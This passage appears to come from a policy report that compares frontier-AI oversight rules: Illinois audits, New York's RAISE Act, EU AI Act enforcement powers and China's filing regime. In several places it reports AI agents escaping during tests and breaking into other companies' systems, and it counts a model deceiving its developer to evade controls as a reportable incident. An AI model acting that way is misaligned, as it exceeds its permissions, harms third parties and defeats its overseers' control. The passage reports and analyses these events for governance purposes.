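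A large developer must give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. To protect trade secrets or security, it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act gives the auditor a right to materials but does not mention running new tests on a model. An auditor could argue that access to the model was necessary to check a claim about its capabilities, but the company could reasonably reply that the audit is about compliance.

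The company receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The two offices can also request access to the report, but only with the redactions the Act permits. The redactions must be necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and the company must describe and justify them.

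Only the attorney general can sue for the main civil penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. They apply to a company that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden statement about its risks, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The audit requirement covers only companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, so the maximum fine for a first violation is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue.

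SB 315 does set one condition for release. From January 1, 2027, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in Illinois until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact persons. The agency can levy $1,000 for each day the statement is missing, but the section gives it no power to reject a complete statement because the model seems dangerous or the tests are unfinished.

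### An auditor without the records

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a test for biological weapons before every release. In 2028 its auditor asks for the raw test results for the latest model, and the developer supplies a two-page summary. The auditor asks again and the developer refuses.

If the results are reasonably necessary for the audit, the refusal breaches section 10, the section the auditor is checking. The report must therefore describe whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviation and the reason for it, and recommend improvements. It must also describe the auditor's methods and what kind of information the auditor reviewed, so a reader should be able to see that the auditor worked from a summary. The Act requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards. In financial auditing, such standards may lead an auditor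 to qualify its opinion or decline to give one.

The auditor can't do much more than report the refusal. The Act provides no procedure for asking the state to order disclosure and rules out private lawsuits over violations. It also lets the developer impose confidentiality requirements, which might stop the auditor from approaching the attorney general before the report is published. The whistleblower protections cover employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents and don't clearly extend to an outside firm's staff. The auditor could resign, and the developer would then need a replacement to meet its duty for that year.

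The company has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a redacted version. It may redact details of the biological test if public safety requires it. It would struggle to justify redacting its refusal to give access, and claiming full compliance could violate the ban on misleading statements. But the Act doesn't require the company to hand over the missing results after the report, repeat the audit or adopt the recommendations.

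The attorney general could then sue, although the penalty clause does not list denial of records as a separate offence. The state would probably argue that an audit without necessary records was not the independent audit that section 10 requires. The company would answer that it had hired a qualified auditor and published the signed report, and that the raw results were not necessary. Both readings are plausible, and no court has ruled on the clause.

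The attorney general and the emergency agency "shall review" reports of critical safety incidents, but they have no duty to review audit reports or act on them. The Act also doesn't authorise them to suspend the model during a dispute. The developer could release its next model the following day if it had published a transparency report and kept its disclosure statement current. Skipping the promised test would be a separate violation, but the attorney general would also have to prove that without having seen the results.

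### New York's bar on unreasonable risk

The New York legislature at first passed a stronger measure, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which barred large developers from releasing any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", as quoted by JD Supra. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed to amend it. Her memorandum criticised its broad obligations as too vague, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the amended Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

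The RAISE Act's bar on risky releases probably did not survive the amendments. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that they replaced much of the Act with text similar to California's, which has no such bar. It lists the key provisions as safety plans, transparency reports and incident disclosures. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* advises developers to prepare a framework and meet the transparency duties. This evidence is indirect, and MultiState also reports that several important provisions of the original Act remained. But a bar on risky releases would be the Act's most consequential duty, so a law firm advising developers would probably have mentioned it.

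Even the original bar did not give an external examiner the power to hold back a release. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* names the attorney general as the enforcer of the unamended Act. The developer would have made its own judgment at release, and the attorney general could then have gone to court to prove that the risk was unreasonable. Missing evidence would have made this harder to prove. The attorney general might have argued that releasing a model before finishing its biological tests was itself unreasonable, but the wording concerned the risk the model created, so a court could have demanded proof of that risk.

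The amended Act covers the same class of models as SB 53 when developed or operated in New York, and it exempts academic research. It requires no third-party audit, so it gives no outsider a right to records. The state's Department of Financial Services receives broad powers to write and enforce rules, and developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, well below the amounts in the original bill. Wilson Sonsini notes that New York, like Illinois, expressly bars private lawsuits under its Act.

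| Law | Start | What an outsider examines | Who receives the audit report | Maximum penalty for the developer | What must come before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Nothing, unless the developer arranges it | No audit required | $1 million per violation | A transparency report, at the latest on the same day |
| California SB 813 | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 | Nothing, unless the developer hires a verifier | No recipient specified | None | Nothing |
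| California AB 1405 | Registration from January 1, 2029 | Controls for compliance with state law, if someone commissions an audit | The audited company | None; the auditor can lose its registration | Nothing |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | Compliance with the framework and reporting duties, and internal controls | The developer, then the public and two state offices in redacted form | $1 million, then $3 million | A disclosure statement and a transparency report |
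| New York RAISE Act, as amended | January 1, 2027 | Nothing, unless the developer arranges it | No audit required | $1 million, then $3 million | A transparency report |

### Choosing and paying the auditor

A compulsory audit does little good if the developer can hire a friendly auditor. Illinois forbids the company and the auditor to hold a financial interest in each other, and it forbids payment that depends on the results. But the company chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year. An auditor that hopes to be rehired has a reason to avoid a harsh report, even when its fee for the current year is secure.

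Illinois does not accredit auditors. They must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier-model safety, but the Act creates no body to verify this in advance. California's criteria for verifiers are due on the day the Illinois audit duty begins, and its registration requirement starts a year later, so the first audits could begin before any state has a working register. An Illinois developer may choose an auditor designated by California but doesn't have to.

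California's rules on conflicts of interest are more detailed. Under AB 1405, an auditor may not evaluate its own work or assign someone who held a responsible job in the audited area during the previous 12 months. Individuals may not negotiate for a job with the company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft also barred them from accepting such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the signed text omits that restriction, so even a lead auditor could apply to the company as soon as the audit ends.

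Strict rules also have a drawback, because few people know enough about frontier models to audit a developer, and many of them have worked for one. People in this field also change employers often, as the contributors to *Trust but Verify* show. Since working on the report, one author has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. A long ban on such moves could leave auditors with little current knowledge, while a short one could leave an auditor thinking about how a future employer will react to the audit.

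A public licence would reduce the developer's influence without solving the shortage of skilled auditors. Under Trahan's plan, CAISI could withdraw a licence from a lenient verifier, as California can end a designation. A New York State Senate bill would have a state office accredit verifiers based on their expertise and ability to manage conflicts of interest, and revoke accreditation when necessary. The threat of losing a licence would be strongest if the licensing office sometimes repeated an audit itself, but that would require staff with the same scarce skills. A state could also assign auditors to companies and collect the fees, so that an auditor's next contract would not depend on pleasing the last client, but none of the enacted laws does this.

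### Audits that follow the release

An annual audit will usually come too late to affect the release it examines. A developer might hire the auditor that Illinois requires in January 2028, release a model in March and receive the report in December. Because the Act allows 30 days for publication, the public might not learn until January 2029 that the company had skipped a test. The Act requires the company to retain an auditor every year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The first audit may also cover only a short period, because the duty to maintain a framework begins on the same day as the audit duty.

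Accounting Today published a similar objection to the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July 2026. The writer called its audits and reporting duties real progress but complained that the "entire architecture responds to things after they're discovered". The criticism also applies to Illinois. It is most serious for harms that happen quickly and cannot be undone, such as a biological attack carried out with a model's help, because a published account of the broken procedure would come too late.

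Supporters can reply that the audit affects decisions before it takes place. Employees who expect an outsider to inspect the file have a reason to run the promised test and keep the results. An executive who overrides them knows that the report may call the decision a material deviation and that the attorney general will receive a copy. If the model later injures someone, the victim cannot sue under the Illinois Act but can still bring any claim that other laws allow. The victim's lawyer could then use the published audit to argue that the company knew its safeguards were failing.

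This reply is convincing for companies that already want to follow their frameworks and need help resisting pressure to launch. It is weaker for a company that expects a large advantage from releasing first, because a $1 million fine may cost it less than a month's delay. The effect on behaviour is also untested, since no Illinois audit has taken place and the parts of California's system that concern auditors are not yet operating.

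Developers can also reduce the risk of a bad report by promising less, without improving safety. Illinois penalises a company for failing to follow its own framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to thresholds and safeguards, but the company chooses their content. A framework that says the company "may consult" outside experts will be easier to follow than one that promises a completed test from a named laboratory. Publication offers some protection, since customers and rivals can see when a framework has become vaguer. Trahan's test of whether safeguards are adequate addresses the weakness more directly, but it requires private verifiers to judge adequacy without a settled standard.

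Incident reports could reveal problems between audits. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and Illinois gives them 72 hours. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require developers to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But many near misses do not count as critical safety incidents. An incident must generally involve death, injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which is defined as one involving more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls can also count, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The July breach of Hugging Face, which caused no known deaths, might not have qualified.

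A legislature could give audits more influence over releases without asking the auditor to certify a model as safe. It could forbid a developer from deploying its next frontier model until it had corrected the material deviations found in its last audit, including any refusal to provide records. The auditor would still judge only the developer's conduct, and the developer would know what it had to fix. But every adverse finding would then threaten a launch, giving developers more reason to choose a lenient auditor, so the state would probably have to take that choice away from them first.

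## The case for a regulator that can compel an evaluation and restrict a model: the EU AI Act

Under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand a developer's test results and fine the developer for withholding them. When an Illinois developer refuses to hand over the same results, its auditor can do little except record the refusal. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, can also demand access to a model, test it, and ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it, though the developer doesn't need a permit to launch the model.

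This design avoids a queue because the Commission can choose which models to examine. A licensing office has to decide on every model, including harmless ones, while each developer waits. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) reports that Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind an open letter on enforcement, argued that regulators should concentrate on the few companies building the most capable models and shouldn't wait for a major incident.

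The legal power to compel is useful even when a developer cooperates. After the breach of Hugging Face and similar break-ins by Anthropic's models during tests, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Commission documents. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relays a Euronews report that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In the same position, CAISI could only have made another voluntary request.

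The Commission first holds "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and uses its formal powers only when these are not sufficient, as it explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A developer has more reason to be frank in these dialogues if it knows that the Commission can demand the answer later.

The drawback, as with the Illinois audit, is that scrutiny may begin only after people are using the model. The developer can keep selling the model until someone notices a problem, obtains the evidence and acts on it.

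### What developers must do without being asked

The Act's strictest duties for AI models apply to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its category for the most capable models. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

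Article 55 gives these providers four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming, and document that testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks, including risks that stem from developing the model;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intrusion.

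Providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The Commission may therefore hear about a model before its release, but the notice doesn't start a waiting period.

Article 55 does not require outside testing. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, however, told Portuguese reporters in November that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to have external experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but don't create duties, presents internal testing and independent external testing as alternatives. A Code of Practice that companies sign voluntarily sets a firmer expectation of outside testing.

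### From a question to a fine

The Commission's online edition of the Act sets out the enforcement powers in *Article 90*, *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the details. It took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

| Step | Legal trigger | Provider's rights |
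|---|---|---|
| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | The panel has reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category | No right to reply at this stage |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission needs the information to assess compliance | To know the legal basis, purpose and deadline, and to ask for more time |
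| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information gathered is insufficient to assess compliance, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk | To know the reasons for the access request, and to object to an appointed expert |
| Request for measures (Article 93) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate"; a request for mitigation also needs a serious and substantiated concern arising from an evaluation | To respond first, unless the matter is urgent, and to offer commitments during a dialogue |
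| Fine (Article 101) | The provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act or failed to comply with one of the requests above | To see the file, answer preliminary findings and go to court |

The Commission doesn't have to go through every step. In June, it appointed 60 independent experts to the scientific panel, as announced in the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). An alert from the panel needs votes from at least a simple majority of members, according to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2025), which means 31 votes in a full panel. An alert permits the Commission to use its powers but doesn't require it to. The AI Office can also open an evaluation without one.

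Before an evaluation, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then demand much better access than most outside evaluators get by invitation. Under the implementing regulation, this can include the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access the developer gives its own staff. The Commission can make the developer switch off logs of the examiners' activity where the evaluation's confidentiality or integrity requires it. The developer must ensure that technical constraints don't materially impede the work. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, supported broad access in its comments on the draft because it wanted rigorous, independent evaluations.

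Article 93 allows the Commission to request three kinds of measures. It can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mainly concern documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative. It can also ask the provider to mitigate a systemic risk, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If, during a dialogue with the Commission, the provider offers to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter.

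A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a Commission request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. But the Commission can't switch off the model itself, so a determined provider could keep selling it during the dispute.

Providers have stronger procedural rights against a fine than against a restriction. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. For restrictions and other measures, Article 94 applies the rights that EU product law gives businesses, including at least 10 working days to respond unless urgency makes that impossible. A provider can challenge a binding decision in the EU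 courts, but the decision stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

### Can the Commission act before release?

Much of the Act suggests that an external examiner cannot legally hold back a release. It applies to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose AI models in the Union, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The definition of such a model, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* page, excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Article 2(8) also exempts testing and development before that point. Recital 97, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024), confirms that the duties apply if the model later goes on the market.

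The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before opening formal proceedings, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". This is the closest thing in the Act's enforcement rules to a power to withhold a frontier model. The Commission must show that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence so far appears to show a breach.

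It is uncertain whether the Commission could use this power before a first release. The wording is broad enough to cover one, because "making available" in EU product law means every commercial supply of a product, including the first. But the Commission would also have to find an infringement, which is harder. If the Act doesn't yet apply to an unreleased model, the developer may not have broken any rule by leaving it untested. The Commission could try to rely on a duty that applies earlier, such as the duty to notify it of the model, but it would still have to explain why a missed notification created an urgent risk.

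A developer could also challenge the implementing regulation, because the Commission can't use one to give itself powers that the Act doesn't contain. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions, one on arrangements for evaluations and the other on procedures and safeguards for fines. Neither mentions blocking a release. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's availability and that an interim order only imposes the restriction sooner. No court appears to have ruled on the point.

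The public argument has been about a different case, in which a model escapes while its developer is testing it. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test. Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts were questioning how far the Commission's powers extended. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator on the Act, argued that the rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase".

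Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier rejected this, telling AFP that the law can apply "starting from the testing phase" if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* was more cautious, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

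Regnier's interpretation is plausible, since a model that attacks other companies is no longer confined to the research the exemption protects. The lawmakers can reply that an accidental escape doesn't place a product on the market. Even if the Commission is right, its argument applies only after an escape, so it wouldn't cover a model that stays in the laboratory until launch day, however little the developer has tested it.

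### Is missing evidence enough?

The examiner in the earlier example has finished 10 of 20 tests after 30 days, but none of the tests on biological weapons. In the EU, the developer may release the model on day 31, because the Act sets no waiting period. The missing tests give the AI Office a reason to look further. If the developer's documents don't show whether it has complied with the Act, the AI Office may evaluate the model under Article 92. The model stays on sale while the AI Office collects evidence.

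Article 93 is less clear about restrictions. The Commission can ask for mitigation only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, so the absence of a test isn't enough. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall has no such condition. Read literally, it would let the Commission restrict a model because evidence about biological weapons is missing, if the restriction were necessary and appropriate.

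A court might not accept the literal reading, because the Commission would then need a substantiated concern to ask for a better filter but not to recall the whole model. EU law also requires public measures to be proportionate, so the Commission would have to explain why a fast evaluation or a limited restriction wouldn't be enough. EU courts allow authorities to take precautions while the science is uncertain, but in *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), a case about antibiotics in animal feed, the Court of First Instance held that a purely hypothetical risk does not justify them. Ten missing tests would make a weak case by themselves, but a stronger one if a similar model had already given useful help with a pathogen.

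The Commission has a better argument if the missing evidence is itself a breach. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate its model using state-of-the-art methods. A developer that released a model with strong scientific abilities without ever testing it for biological misuse would probably have breached that requirement. The Commission could then seek a fine and, in an urgent case, order an interim restriction.

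This argument works only if the developer caused the gap. If the developer did its own tests properly and the AI Office's staff completed only 10 of theirs, the developer hasn't broken any rules. If it delayed access the Commission requested, it could be fined, but the Act doesn't require it to suspend sales until the remaining tests are complete.

### What an appointed expert can decide

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model "on its behalf". They report their findings to the Commission, which alone decides whether to request a measure or impose a fine. The Act gives an expert no power to refuse a release, and no procedure for challenging the Commission if it ignores the expert's warning. EU doctrine on delegation limits how much discretion lawmakers could give an outside expert.

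An expert's report that describes a serious danger and supports the claim well may provide the substantiated concern that the Commission needs to request mitigation. An inconclusive report doesn't clearly meet that requirement, although the Commission could cite it as a reason to investigate further.

The implementing regulation addresses the independence problem of privately hired auditors. The Commission chooses the expert, usually through an open call or from its scientific panel. It must consider shared ownership, shared staff and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object, but the Commission may end the appointment on that ground only if the objection clearly proves that the expert doesn't qualify.

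### What the Code of Practice adds

Companies can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, according to Soares, while X accepted only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter calls for qualified, independent evaluators to test a model for systemic risks, in addition to the signatories' own testing.

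The Code has two exceptions to this. A company doesn't need outside evaluators for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. It can also do without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified. In that case the company must take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, but it decides for itself how much that uncertainty matters.

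The second exception may matter because qualified evaluators are scarce and the standard for them is unsettled. The European Commission invited experts to a workshop on the independence and qualifications outside evaluators should have, and said the requirements were still being developed. A strict standard would make evaluators' findings more credible, but would also make it easier for a company to claim that it could find nobody suitable.

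Signatories also write a Safety and Security Model Report before putting a model on the market. It gives the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable and includes any reports from external evaluators, or a justification for having none. The company should send it to the AI Office by the time of release. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later, as long as the company supplies an interim version. The Code does not require the company to wait for a response before releasing the model.

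Meta has not signed the Code. It still has every duty under Article 55, but must show the Commission by other adequate means that it fulfils them. It hasn't promised to hire outside evaluators or send a Model Report before release. The Commission can request equivalent documents under Article 91, and its 2025 guidelines warn that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information and access. Signing has a modest benefit, since the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

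### Private assessors that can block a product

EU law lets private outsiders keep some AI products off the market. Providers of certain "high-risk" AI systems must obtain a certificate from a notified body before selling them. A notified body is an independent assessor, often a private company, that a national authority has designated to check products against EU rules. The systems that need a certificate include AI in products that already require outside certification, such as many medical devices, and biometric systems whose makers haven't fully applied EU-recognised technical standards. Most other high-risk providers, such as makers of hiring software, assess themselves.

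Under the rules for biometric systems, the outside examiner, called a notified body, comes close to having the power to withhold approval for insufficient evidence. It can ask the provider for more evidence or further tests, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. If the system doesn't meet the requirements, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. The provider can appeal, but it can't lawfully put the system on the market until it has a certificate. Silence or delay from the notified body therefore holds up the release, whereas by default it doesn't hold up the release of a frontier model.

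A notified body's power to refuse a certificate applies to AI systems, which the Act treats separately from general-purpose models. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds components such as a user interface. A notified body could refuse to certify a biometric product built on a frontier model, but the model's developer could still offer the model to everyone else. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models doesn't provide for certificates from notified bodies. A general chatbot also doesn't become high-risk merely because the model behind it is very capable.

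The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as biometrics and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those dates, the AI Act doesn't require a notified body's certificate to sell these systems, although older laws on products such as medical devices may still require one.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent one set to leading developers, asking about security, independent external evaluations and how they monitor models after release, and another to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data.

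Much of the Commission's later work concerned the summer's escapes. OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed it before the first incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page lists a special meeting of the panel about loss of control on October 9. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies.

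On November 6 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which had taken place in Europe, which models were responsible and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes seemed not to know what their agents were doing. Companies can't report information they don't have, even if the law requires them to report incidents.

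"Investigation" may be too strong a word for these exchanges. Virkkunen told ECO that the first actions are always requests for information and that investigations could follow. By early December, there seem to have been no reports of a compelled evaluation, interim measure, restriction or fine under these powers. So developers have had to answer questions, but none appears to have had to change a release because of the Act's enforcement.

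The Commission may lack the staff to go much further. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 people there worked on AI safety. AFP later reported about 125 staff in the whole office, and Benifei considered its staffing nowhere near enough. The Commission also faces political pressure. When the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned of severe consequences.

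The Commission is building secure environments where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). But it took months to test Anthropic's Mythos after US export control orders, AFP reported, and an EU official acknowledged that this could happen again. If the US government forbade a developer to share a model abroad, the Commission might be able to fine the developer for refusing access, but it still couldn't test the model.

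## Security assessment and filing before release in China

In China, the company behind a public chatbot has to assess the service, report to the state and, in practice, obtain a filing number before launch. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a developer can launch a model and deal with the Commission's questions afterwards. China's system seems to come closer to approval before release than any other in force for general-purpose AI. It is less clear whether Chinese law gives officials a veto, or whether they look for the dangers that worry people about frontier models.

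China has no comprehensive AI law. The State Council, its cabinet, put one in its legislative plan in 2023, but it was still not in force when *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviewed the Chinese rules. The duties come instead from measures issued by government departments.

### Which services have to file

The main text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them with six other authorities in July 2023, and they took effect that August. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, but not to internal research and use (*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, 2026).

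Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". The phrase comes from 2018 internet rules, which cover forums, chat rooms, short videos and any other service that lets the public express opinions or can incite people to act. An April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures would have required an assessment for every public generative AI service (Library of Congress, 2023). The final wording is narrower, but this seems to have made little difference. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) reports that in practice the filing duty applies to all public-facing AI services, including foreign ones and programming interfaces that users can access.

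Article 1 of the Interim Measures lists their purposes as promoting the "healthy development" of generative AI, safeguarding national security and the public interest, and protecting people's rights. The 2018 rules also cite social order. The argument behind these rules is that a service that reaches millions of people can spread unlawful material or help to organise a crowd before officials can react, so the provider should have its controls ready at launch. Supporters of pre-release testing elsewhere make a similar argument about cyberattacks, but the Chinese authorities were mainly concerned with speech and collective action.

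Local governments also use filing to promote the industry. Shenzhen, for example, has offered companies up to 1 million yuan for each algorithm they register, according to Pi and colleagues.

### A report in law

According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the security assessment rules, the provider can do the assessment itself or hire a third party. The assessment covers matters such as security staff, verification of users' identities, logs, complaint handling and arrangements for helping the police. The provider sends a report to the local cyberspace office and the police before the service goes online.

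Officials review the written report and can inspect the company if they think it necessary. Provincial authorities must bring in experts when a service carries relatively major security risks. If the report has gaps, or the provider used a plainly unsuitable method, officials must order it to repeat the assessment by a deadline. Insufficient evidence is therefore enough for officials to act, even if they haven't found that the service is dangerous. But the rules don't require the provider to wait for a reply to its first report before release, or to keep the service offline while it repeats the assessment. If the provider refuses to do an assessment at all, officials announce publicly that the service has security risks and place it under supervision.

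The algorithm filing looks even less like a licence. Article 24 of the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which the Interim Measures apply to generative AI, gives a provider ten working days after starting its service to file. Under Article 25, the authorities have 30 working days to issue a number if the documents are complete, or to refuse with reasons if they aren't. Going by that text, a company could lawfully run a chatbot for weeks without a number.

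The CAC may have chosen filing over licensing because China's Administrative Licensing Law does not let central government departments create a new licence through their own rules. The Interim Measures are rules of that kind, so the CAC could use them to require companies to submit documents, but would have needed a higher-ranking law or regulation to create a formal permit.

### An approval in practice

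Pi and colleagues call the system "pre-market approval" and write that deployment without a filing number is illegal. They distinguish between filing an algorithm and filing a large model. Algorithm filing takes place online, and officials mainly check that the provider has followed the procedure. Filing a large model also involves meetings with the local CAC office, testing and repeated consultation. The company must submit its service agreement, its rules for data labellers, its blocked keywords and its test questions. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the offline part of this process.

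A company that launches without completing the process risks a forced takedown or a fine, and the people responsible can face criminal liability in extreme cases. Private companies also help enforce the process. On July 31, 2023, a leading app-store operator announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services without the required permits, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, an analysis for the law firm Han Kun (解 and 赵, 2023). Some app stores now ask for a filing number before they list an app.

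The official notices list many completed filings. In 2025, 446 generative AI services completed national filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Local offices also registered 330 applications under a lighter procedure for those that call a filed model through its programming interface. Another 48 services completed filing in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and 72 more did so in March and April.

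These notices record completed filings, so they can't show how many applications officials turned down. There seems to be no published count of refusals. Even a complete count would probably understate the state's influence, because officials can hold back a release by repeatedly asking for changes, without refusing the application.

The evidence on delay is also thin. According to GMT8 Press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), Beijing officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months by giving companies one-on-one guidance. The city had completed filings for 216 large models by then. The reduced average is still twice the 30-day window in Trump's June 2026 order.

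Pi and colleagues worked from public documents and couldn't observe how officials check a submission or whether they have the staff to do it well. Still, the evidence supports the view that the system is a formality under the written rules but works as an approval requirement in practice, at least for large models. This difference matters most to a company that officials keep waiting, because it may have no written refusal to challenge, and a court would have no clear rule for judging the delay at that step.

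### What the tests measure

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has set out how providers should test their services since it took effect on November 1, 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but Pi and colleagues describe it as the working benchmark for large-model filing. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The figures below come from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

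| What the provider tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | 96 percent acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10 percent of each type of data | 98 percent acceptable |
| Answers to questions designed to draw out harmful content | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | 90 percent free of all 31 listed risks |
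| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5 percent refused |

The last test stops a company from passing with a model that refuses anything sensitive. Its questions must cover subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so the model has to discuss them in an acceptable way.

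Eight of the 31 risks are kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting terrorism or spreading false information. Nine concern discrimination. The rest concern commercial violations, personal rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in fields such as medicine. The list doesn't include cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control over AI. The 2018 rules mention a risk of "losing control", but this refers to control over social mobilisation.

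Some dangerous answers could still count as failures. An explanation of how to spread a pathogen, for example, might come under the promotion of terrorism or the catch-all category of content that other laws prohibit. But a model with a very dangerous capability can pass, because the standard tests whether the model gives forbidden answers. A frontier evaluation of biological risk is meant to measure how much a model could help a determined person, including someone who has got around its filters.

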